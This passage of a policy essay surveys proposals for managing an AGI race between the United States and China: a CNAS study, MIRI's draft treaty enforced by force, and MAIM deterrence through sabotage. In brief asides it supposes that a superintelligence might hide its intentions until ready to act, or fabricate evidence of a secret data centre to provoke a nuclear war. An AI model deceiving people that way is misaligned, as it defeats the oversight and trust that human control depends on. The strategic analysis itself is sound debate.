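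The Versailles case supports this reply more than it supports the case against treaties. By Dodge and Hochberg's own account, Germany's violations were known, so better inspection would have changed little, whereas firmer enforcement might have changed a lot. A stronger example for their side is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people in breach of a 1972 convention that had no inspectors. Western governments did not grasp the programme's size until defectors described it. AI could resemble that case if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for a dangerous system, because a small breach could then be decisive.

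Dodge and Hochberg's alternative has a similar weakness. To show how badly governments police chips, they cite a smuggling case in Singapore and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. If officials cannot track hardware well enough for a treaty, they will also struggle to deny it to China. But Dodge and Hochberg are right that the two failures have different consequences. Poorly enforced export controls can still slow a rival, whereas a poorly enforced treaty might slow only the party that keeps it.

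### The CNAS study

Jacob Stokes, who wrote *Superpowers and AGI* for CNAS, is more doubtful than Aschenbrenner about what AGI would bring. A former national security official in the Obama administration, he does not predict when or whether AGI will arrive. He assumes that it is imminent or already exists and asks how it would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. He describes five mechanisms through which either country might gain or lose power:

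- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- influence over what people around the world read and believe;
- new military capabilities;
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control;
- the political effects that follow from the technology.

Stokes argues that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". Its owner would have to use it to do valuable tasks more cheaply than by other means, which could sometimes prove unworkable. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that Chinese AI developers are not guided by it as Silicon Valley is, and may never be. Both findings weaken the case for desperate measures, because AGI may be worth less than Aschenbrenner thinks and China may be less intent on building it.

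He divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. He warns that the phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. This is a serious problem for anyone planning an attack, because the cusp is the last moment at which a strike could prevent AGI, and it may be impossible to identify.

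Stokes considers diplomacy, espionage, cyber operations and military strikes as ways to respond if China pulls ahead, perhaps through a surprise breakthrough. He wants AGI on the agenda in diplomatic channels with both allies and China, and he rejects both unmanaged competition and "unrealistic cooperation". He also advises Washington to "[p]repare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first". He considers theft legally and morally defensible because China has allegedly stolen so much from American companies, but says it has been decades since American intelligence agencies organised themselves to steal technology.

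*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes on sabotage and bombing. A country that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems by infiltrating its facilities or through cyberattacks. Stokes reasons that "[c]yberattacks to sabotage AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation" because states already treat cyberattacks to some extent as normal behaviour short of war. He writes that "[d]ata centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", but that bombing "would cross a major threshold that heretofore has not been crossed" between the two countries. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* also reports his judgement that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war.

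He formally recommends only the exercise to "test when and how the United States might intervene". At an online event on 3 September he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. Officials would also have to choose targets and weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

### The reaction to the study

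The South China Morning Post reported the study in an article that other papers reprinted, including The Star, which ran it as *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). That headline is fair if the reader notices the word "consider", which later headlines dropped. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal", 2026) told German readers that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centres. Collins (2026), in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presented the bombing as Stokes's advice. Stokes did not advise bombing, but the criticism had a basis in what he wrote, because he asked officials to weigh strikes, including preventive strikes before China had AGI.

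William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, an American watchdog, said that striking data centres over how China "might or might not" use them in future would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. Chinese state media likened the idea to terrorism, according to WinFuture. Hu Xijin, the former chief editor of a Chinese state newspaper, said that China would extend its retaliation beyond the Asia-Pacific and fire missiles at the American mainland, according to the Taiwanese news outlet 三立新聞網 (*華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*). Hu does not speak for the government, but American planners could not safely assume that he is wrong.

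Someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's view of nuclear weapons could answer Hartung that waiting would be worse, because a China with superintelligence might disarm the United States without a war. That answer justifies the risk only if AGI would defeat nuclear deterrence and American intelligence could tell that AGI was close. Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance and cautions that it may arrive without warning, so his own analysis supports Hartung more than it supports a strike.

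### What this view implies for a pause

Some people who want to reach advanced AI first would accept limits on it. Aschenbrenner's plan ends with limits, which the United States would offer from a position of strength, and the AEI commentary on slowing down assumes that America would stay ahead of China. But they would resist a pause if they thought it would make their country lose its lead. Dodge and Hochberg think any treaty China might sign would do that, and they consider going as fast as possible the only plausible way to stay ahead. A pause that froze the American lead would suit Washington better, but Beijing would have little reason to accept it. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees little sign of any arms control agreement on AI.

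Some people who hold this view would also consider using force to keep the lead, although the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s to preserve its nuclear monopoly. An American president who bombed a Chinese data centre might say the attack was meant to enforce a halt on behalf of humanity, but if American laboratories continued the same work, Beijing would see it as an attempt to keep China behind.

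Chinese leaders can reason the same way. If they come to believe that the first country with AGI will dominate the rest, they have as much reason to fear American data centres as Washington has to fear theirs, and more urgent reason while the United States is ahead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) regard an all-out race driven by that belief as a serious danger to the United States. They would rather make it resilient enough to withstand a rival reaching AGI, so that neither government feels it has to strike first.

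## The case for a worldwide ban backed by force

Supporters of a worldwide ban on superintelligence think it hardly matters which country builds it first, because they expect it to kill everyone regardless. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known version of this argument in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how advanced AI might escape human control. A week earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published its letter asking for a six-month pause, and Yudkowsky declined to sign it because he thought it asked for far too little.

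In the essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called on governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips and every large training run. Governments would cap the computing power anyone, including armed forces, could use for training, and lower the cap as developers found more efficient methods. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

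Some readers thought Yudkowsky was proposing nuclear strikes. He replied that he meant conventional weapons, and that the nuclear risk lay in how the other country might retaliate. Critics could point to an earlier interview in which he had imagined a treaty under which the United States and China would use nuclear weapons to enforce a ban. He later withdrew that remark and apologised. He also conceded that threatening a country that had signed no agreement would be extraordinary, and said he did not expect governments to adopt his plan.

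### Why a breach anywhere would threaten everyone

Yudkowsky believes that nobody knows how to control a machine much cleverer than people. Engineers usually learn by trial and error, but a superintelligence could hide its intentions until it was ready to act, so they might get only one attempt. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), he argues that who should decide about a dangerous product depends on whom it can kill. If it endangers only willing customers, he would leave the matter to them and the company. Cigarette smoke also harms people nearby, so cities and countries can make their own rules. Superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the world, so even if data centres were legal only in Iceland, everyone else would still be in danger. He concludes that only an international treaty can deal with it.

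For the same reason, he sees little value in partial success. In his view, shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would only delay everyone's death a little, whereas stopping one coal-fired power station makes the world slightly cooler than it would have been.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, they think the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

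Yudkowsky published his 2026 essay after an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In a debate with Liron Shapira, the AI engineer John Alioto argued that the *Time* essay was violent rhetoric that had helped create the conditions for the attack. Shapira rejected the charge (*Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*).

Yudkowsky argues that private violence could not stop AI. Another executive would replace Altman, and if a government ruined one company, its competitors would buy the chips. He also distinguishes between lawful and unlawful force. In a well-run state, force comes from a few known sources under rules that people can learn, so they can avoid it by obeying. He wants the ban to work the same way, so that every government knows in advance what would bring an attack and chooses not to do it. One reader objected that states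 can be capricious too. The objection has some weight, because force is predictable only when those who use it follow clear rules, and a government may not.

### What the draft agreement would prohibit

MIRI has published two versions of a treaty. The earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares in 2025. Scher and colleagues published the later one in November 2025. Both set the same limits on the number of computing operations used in training.

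| Training | Rule in the November 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These limits are severe. MIRI would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Biden's 2023 order set its threshold a hundred times higher, at 10^26, and only required developers to report those runs. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above MIRI's limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model then close to the state of the art, took about three times the limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they set a low limit on training because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities beforehand and they do not know where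 the danger begins.

Developers could evade the limits by training models on hidden chips, so within 120 days each member would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Those 16 chips would take around a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to reach the banned level. Members would update their registers of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

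Better algorithms could still defeat the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer could build an equally capable model after four years with about an eightieth of the computation. The draft therefore restricts research into more capable or efficient training methods, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. It permits work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. The book's version also restricts research into any approach to AI other than machine learning.

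Governments would interview scientists, monitor where they worked and punish those who did forbidden research, which would be exceptional in most democracies. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, so governments could keep track of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that a state could abuse such powers, but reply that superintelligence built under present conditions might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history.

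The ban could last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving the problem of control. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence altogether and instead proposes delaying it until 2040 so that the world can prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

MIRI's plan also depends on an early start. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues did not think existing models could do much to advance AI research by themselves, so they focused on training. They warned that once models could do this, governments would also have to control how people used them, which would require more intrusive monitoring. The laboratory employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 were worried about much the same development.

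### Countries outside the agreement

A country that refused to join would lose access to the technology. Only members could run AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and in the book's version members would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them. Reluctant governments would have a reason to join because members could keep using existing AI systems under supervision.

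Members could withdraw after giving 12 months' notice, as they can from many arms control treaties. But a departing country would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could attack it. MIRI's researchers want to prevent countries from doing what North Korea did when it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to test a bomb.

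### Who could order an attack, and on what evidence

Under both drafts, members should normally try trade restrictions and sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. If these fail, members may sabotage AI projects through cyber operations, seize chips, and use military force to destroy hardware or disable facilities. They may skip the earlier steps in an emergency, and a training run that might finish within weeks would give them a reason to declare one.

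Any member could order an attack without a council's prior approval. The member would need "credible evidence" that a state or other actor was working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules, or was about to. Neither draft defines credible evidence. Both presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so the attacker would not have to prove intent. MIRI's researchers base this power on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, a reading that many lawyers would dispute.

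The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not annex territory or use the attack to change a regime. The other members would promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation. It is hard to imagine China keeping that promise after an American missile landed on its territory, or the United States keeping it after a Chinese missile landed on American soil.

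In both versions, an Executive Council would review each attack afterwards. The book's council has 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most matters by majority. In the November draft, the council begins with only the United States and China, and both must agree to its decisions, so either could presumably block a finding that it had attacked without good reason.

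The consensus rule also affects inspections. If Chinese officials suspected a secret training run at an undeclared American site, the United States could veto a special inspection, and China would still have the right to attack on its own evidence. Each country would have its own intelligence services as well as inspectors at the other's declared facilities, so China would know more than it does today. But the draft is still weakest in this kind of dispute, which is the most likely to cause a major war.

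Scher and colleagues hope members would use the dispute-settlement procedure first. An accused government would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. They chose short deadlines so that worried members could safely wait, but they admit no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. MIRI's *Summary* describes the agreement as an attempt to avert military conflict by giving states workable alternatives. Still, if each member judges its own evidence, other governments cannot easily predict when it will attack, and Yudkowsky preferred state force for its predictability.

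### Belfield's three responses

In 2022, Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, imagined a government that has convincing evidence that a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and that fears for its own interests or values. He called this the "rival AI deployment problem" and considered three responses: acquiescing, reaching an agreement before deployment, or threatening coercion.

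Acquiescence avoids a war but lets the rival decide how safe its system must be and what to use it for. Belfield doubted that a great power would accept this, though he noted that some have accepted enormous losses. Britain gave way to the United States as the leading power without fighting, and the Soviet Union ended without a major war.

A government that chose coercion could begin with sanctions, move on to sabotage and finally threaten air strikes. Iran had faced all three over its nuclear programme. Belfield expected sanctions and sabotage to delay a determined rival but not stop it, and each failure would tempt the government to try something more dangerous.

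Belfield therefore thought an agreement might be the least bad choice. The parties would promise not to deploy advanced AI until they could prove that it would behave as intended, and they would settle in advance what it could be used for. Medical research would cause little argument, but research in fundamental physics would cause more because it might lead to new weapons. He was unsure whether a state could convince its rivals that it was keeping the promise, even with inspectors in its data centres.

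Belfield's agreement would let a country build advanced AI and would regulate what the country did next. MIRI's researchers would stop the country much earlier, because they think an uncontrollable system becomes dangerous before anyone decides to deploy it. Belfield also thought the three responses might work together, as arms control and deterrence arguably did during the Cold War. MIRI's plan combines two of them, since the countries that joined would limit themselves by agreement and coerce the rest.

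### The danger of threatening a nuclear power

Soon after the *Time* essay appeared, a critic asked readers to imagine that Xi Jinping was convinced that AI would destroy humanity. Xi tells the United States to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research within six months, or China will bomb data centres in Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance that the United States would comply at below 1 per cent. Washington would suspect a bluff and worry that giving in would invite further demands from China and others. It would probably move its data centres out of reach and speed up its AI research in the hope of finding a defence.

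When the six months ran out, Xi would have to back down or start a war with a nuclear power. Either way, the threat would have raised the risk of nuclear war without reducing the danger from AI, and might have increased that danger by making the Americans hurry. A coalition would be stronger than China alone, but it would face the same choice if a nuclear-armed country refused to join and ignored all other pressure.

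The critic also argued that if governments feared AI enough to risk nuclear war, they could surely agree on less dangerous steps, such as spending trillions on safety research or cutting off a rogue state's chips and internet access. The critic added that a hostile AI might exploit the threat by fabricating evidence of a secret data centre and letting the nuclear powers fight over it. The critic accepted that Yudkowsky's proposal might make sense to the few people who are nearly certain of extinction.

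Scher and colleagues cite the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, so these precedents do little to answer the central objection. The international response to North Korea, which does have them, has consisted mainly of sanctions, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these did not stop its programme.

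### When only one side believes

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a government that understood the danger would not want to break the ban. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website, they compare superintelligence with nuclear war. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite international opposition, but it has never used them, because its leaders do not want to die. Someone who expects a country to cheat, they suggest, is imagining a leader who sees a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They think that chance of wealth and power does not exist, because nobody could control a superintelligence well enough to profit from it.

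The reply works if every important government shares the belief. A ban would then serve each country's own interests, and members would need force only against an occasional holdout. But in 2025 Scher and colleagues acknowledged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, and neither Trump nor Xi has accepted one since.

Yudkowsky discusses a case in which Washington and Beijing came to fear AI but North Korea did not. If North Korea stole chips and built a secret data centre, he would have diplomats explain that the site terrified both countries and that they would destroy it with conventional weapons if it did not shut down. He doubts that North Korea would answer with its roughly 50 nuclear bombs, but he would go ahead even if it might. Kim Jong Un could comply without sharing their fear of AI, as long as he believed the threat. The two countries would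 have given him good reason to believe it by halting their own most advanced AI work at great sacrifice. China could also apply heavy economic pressure before anyone fired a missile. The risk of nuclear war would remain, but the threat has a fair chance of working.

The outlook is much worse if only one of the two great powers believes that AI threatens human extinction. An American president who believed this might demand that China stop, but as long as American laboratories kept working, Beijing would see the demand as another attempt to hold China back. The president could show sincerity by stopping American work first, but if the Chinese carried on, they would take the lead. MIRI's draft does not solve this problem, because it assumes that both governments have joined.

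Each government could then act sensibly, given its own beliefs, and the two could still end up at war. One might ignore a threat because it could not believe that anyone would risk nuclear war over a data centre, while the other might carry out the threat because it thought extinction was the alternative, and worse than war. Yudkowsky wants states to announce their intentions plainly and well in advance to prevent such misjudgements. He points to Saddam Hussein, who is thought to have misread American diplomats before he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Plain announcements would help if a government had misunderstood the warning, but would help less if it had understood the warning and thought it was a bluff.

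Shared belief would also have to last. A ban of several decades would outlive many governments, and a new American president or Chinese leader might think their predecessor had been misled. In 2019 the United States, citing Russian violations, withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which both sides had meant to last indefinitely. A great power that left MIRI's agreement would be expected to hand over its chips, and its former partners would have to decide whether to go to war if it refused.

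Scher and colleagues would build up to a ban in stages, starting with steps that governments could take before they agreed about the danger. They suggest a hotline between American and Chinese officials, similar to the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026. They also suggest that countries tell each other where their large data centres are. A government that feared an attack would hesitate to do that, because a list made for inspectors could also help an attacker choose targets.

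## The case for deterrence through threatened sabotage

Some strategists think the world would be safer if rival powers could find and damage each other's data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A government would have less reason to try to dominate others through AI because it would expect them to sabotage the project. The paper was published in March and revised in April. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which issued the 2023 statement on extinction. Eric Schmidt had chaired the American commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang then ran the training-data company Scale AI.

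### Why a bid for dominance would invite sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors combine Aschenbrenner's fear that a rival controlling a superintelligence might dominate everyone else and Yudkowsky's fear that losing control of one would endanger everyone, including the rival's own allies. Either outcome would give a threatened government a reason to stop the project, so the government does not need to know which will happen.

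Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that Russia would trust an American assurance that a superintelligence was only for peaceful use. They worry most about what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" feared the same process. Like Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and Khoja think it could make a short lead decisive.

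Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of steps that a worried government could take, each more drastic than the last:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with a model or its training data, or hackers quietly spoil the training.
3. Open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's cooling system or power supply.
4. Physical attacks on data centres.
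5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

None of this requires a treaty, because each government would act in its own interest, with spies and hackers it already employs. Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as the default, meaning it will restrain the great powers whether or not anyone adopts it as policy. They say they are not advocating attacks, but they want governments to make the standoff more stable by telling each other which projects would provoke a response, improving their cyberattacks so that they rarely need missiles, and building data centres far from cities.

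Inspections would come later. Few governments would open their data centres to foreigners without pressure, and Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would provide that pressure. The same threat could then enforce any limits the governments agreed on. MAIM might therefore lead to a pause in one activity, fully automated AI research, before governments signed a treaty on it.

### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

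The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. The two differ in every feature that made mutual assured destruction work.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | A project that seems likely to give a rival dominance |
| What the other side can observe | Missiles in flight, and usually who launched them | Chips and data centres, but much less of the research inside them |
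| Certainty of the damage | Very high, because enough weapons would survive to retaliate | Unknown, since sabotage might only cause a delay |
| Purpose of the threat | To punish an attack | To prevent a rival from gaining a capability |

The last difference matters most for the risk of war. A government that relies on nuclear retaliation has to act only if somebody attacks it. Under MAIM, a government has to act before the danger is complete, or it may lose the chance. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay for RAND, says that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, because peace then depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

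Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. They now call the parallel a teaching device and say the case for MAIM rests on the features of AI itself. They argue that a saboteur need not survive a first strike, because nobody has struck yet, and need not be identified, because the risk of losing the project is enough to deter. They prefer the comparison with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That example has the same weakness as MIRI's precedents, since Iran had no nuclear weapons. Years of sabotage also did not persuade Iran to stop enriching uranium.

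They also argue that MAIM, despite its name, would only have to delay a destabilising project for some years, until governments could move to a verifiable arrangement.

### Delaney's three claims

It was hard to tell whether the original paper was a forecast or a recommendation. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, separates the two and breaks the forecast into three claims, each depending on the one before. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotage, though he notes that Russia may have a stronger motive because it cannot compete in AI.

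His first claim is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. He gives this a probability of about 70 per cent. Chinese intelligence can follow American laboratories closely, and progress would probably take months or years, so China would have time to notice. But many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and even a superintelligence might struggle to disarm a nuclear power.

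Delaney's second claim is that, if China does expect this, it will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. He puts the probability at 60 per cent. Governments will take great risks to preserve their sovereignty, but China might fear retaliation, or think it could keep up by stealing American models. A defender of MAIM, commenting on an earlier article, suggested that theft is itself a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

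He also puts the third claim, that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war, at 60 per cent. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own work too. But backing down could look weak, and American leaders might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on.

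Multiplying the three figures gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM is correct as a forecast. The same figures give about a 17 per cent chance that China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down, which is probably the most dangerous outcome. The numbers are one researcher's guesses, and they leave out the best case for MAIM, in which the threat works and nobody has to carry it out, because Delaney's second claim requires actual sabotage.

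Whether MAIM is desirable is a separate question. Delaney compares a nuclear war that grew out of sabotage, a joint slowdown by the United States and China, and an American race to superintelligence that China does not interrupt. People's rankings of these outcomes will depend on how bad they think a nuclear war would be, how likely they think researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much they mind sharing the future with the Chinese Communist Party.

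### Where to draw the line

Deterrence is easier when both sides know which act will bring a response. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that no step in an AI project is as unmistakable as a missile launch. A country could advance in many small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), adds that a model that is better at programming will probably also be better at AI research. A red line meant to cover dangerous projects would therefore also cover many ordinary ones.

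Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line where thousands of AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. Abecassis thinks this is about the last point at which anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence. If that time proved too short, inspections would let governments set earlier limits.

Proponents also argue that a vague threat can work. American generals have said they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a country whose power grid fails at least knows that something has happened, while a government watching a foreign laboratory might not know whether the forbidden research had begun.

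In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold considers how a government could misjudge a rival's AI progress. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence and order sabotage. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a new method that made them far more productive. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American policymakers in January 2025 because the company had built it with much less hardware than they expected. Each side would also have good reason to hide its progress and spread false information about it.

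Hendrycks and colleagues say governments could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this argument circular, because a government without inspections may be unable to detect the activity it is threatening to punish, so the other side has less reason to believe the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, because governments would fear a surprise either way. But a government that had announced its readiness to sabotage would also have to act on weak evidence or let its rivals see that the threat was empty.

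### Whether sabotage would stop a determined rival

Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a laboratory that discovered sabotage could restore an earlier one. Attacks on hardware may not be much more effective. Abecassis cites an estimate that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI chips of different kinds sit in many buildings under different owners, who could switch them off once an attack began. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept going at a slower pace.

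A missile campaign would have to hit a large number of targets. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published six days after the original paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat was credible. As Mazarr later summarised their argument, neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The victim could also rebuild, or move its training to surviving sites.

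Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to put underground easily. The supply of advanced chips is also fragile enough that a great power could block it for months or years. A country could reduce these weaknesses, but doing so would take money and time away from research. Sabotage can also work without destroying anything. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the armed forces unable to trust it.

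Rehman and colleagues raised a different difficulty, which is that a government would lose roughly as much by giving up its project as it would in an attack, so it might as well carry on and hope to finish first. The two losses are not quite equal, because a government that stops at the line keeps its data centres and existing models. Still, a few wrecked buildings may seem a small loss to a leader who hopes for permanent dominance. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would probably have to threaten much wider harm, which is the fifth step in Hendrycks's series and the most likely to lead to war.

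### Escalation and the reason to strike early

A state that threatens sabotage has to consider how its rival would respond. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear retaliation. Using missiles would also break a strong norm, since governments treat AI training as a legitimate business and the bombing of data centres as an outrage. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in 2026 weakened the norm a little, but they were part of a conflict that was not about AI.

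Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change. They write that people in 1930 would have found mutual assured destruction absurd. They consider a bid for dominance through superintelligence a possible act of war, and sabotage a form of self-defence. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". For Hendrycks's view to prevail, leaders would have to make an unusually ambitious securitising move by persuading officials, allies and perhaps voters that a foreign company's research can be a kind of attack.

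The series of steps should help contain a crisis, because a government could begin with a cyberattack to show that it was serious and leave time for talks. Better computer security could remove those early steps. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. Supporters of MAIM therefore have a reason to leave laboratories somewhat exposed, and Delaney lists weaker cybersecurity among the policies they might favour. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Laboratories would need security good enough to stop criminals but not the Chinese intelligence services, which would be difficult to arrange.

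MAIM may also reward whoever acts first. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack, so the rival would want to move early. Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes a possible spiral in which each government suspects that the other is about to attack, knows that the other suspects the same, and concludes that it had better go first.

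RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives some support to this fear. It first models the United States and China as playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Players often have more reason to cooperate if they expect to meet again, but a government that expected its rival to win permanent dominance would not be counting on another round.

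Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. They argue that clear warnings and inspections would make this less likely than in an unregulated race. People may still make hurried decisions. In RAND's crisis exercises, Predd and colleagues found that participants who believed AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the American government's usual procedures.

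### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Critics of MAIM still have to explain how to prevent attacks that governments might want to make anyway. Abecassis would have governments threaten sabotage much earlier, over the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. These are easier to monitor than research, but limiting them would stop most advanced AI development and closely resemble MIRI's proposed ban. Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite approach, in which the United States would protect and conceal its projects and threaten massive retaliation against anyone who attacked them. They concede that this would be risky, though it would preserve the chance of an American victory.

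Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, describes three ways a state can discourage attacks on its AI projects in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). It can protect the projects so that an attack would probably fail, threaten retaliation, or reassure its rivals so that they see less need to attack.

Protection includes air defences, stronger buildings, decoys and spare capacity, some of it perhaps in allied countries. The state has to pay for all this in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever the state has left unprotected. Mueller's definition of protection also includes attacks on the rival's weapons before the rival can use them, which could start the war the state was trying to avoid.

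Retaliation may cost less, since great powers already have the forces for it. It works well as a response to a large missile attack, but poorly against a small act of sabotage, because the victim may not know who was responsible and few people would believe a threat of nuclear war over something so minor. Retaliating only against the attacker's AI may not be enough either, because a state that is losing the race might accept the loss of its own AI in order to destroy its rival's more advanced AI. Mueller compares this to giving up a rook to take a queen in chess.

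Reassurance matters because leaders compare an attack with what they expect if they do nothing. Japan went to war in 1941 partly because its leaders saw the alternative as intolerable, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same if they were about to lose the race to AGI. The United States could reassure China by sharing technology, making its research more open or deliberately leaving its data centres vulnerable. But China's leaders would judge American promises by American actions, and any benefits would have to continue for as long as China did not attack.

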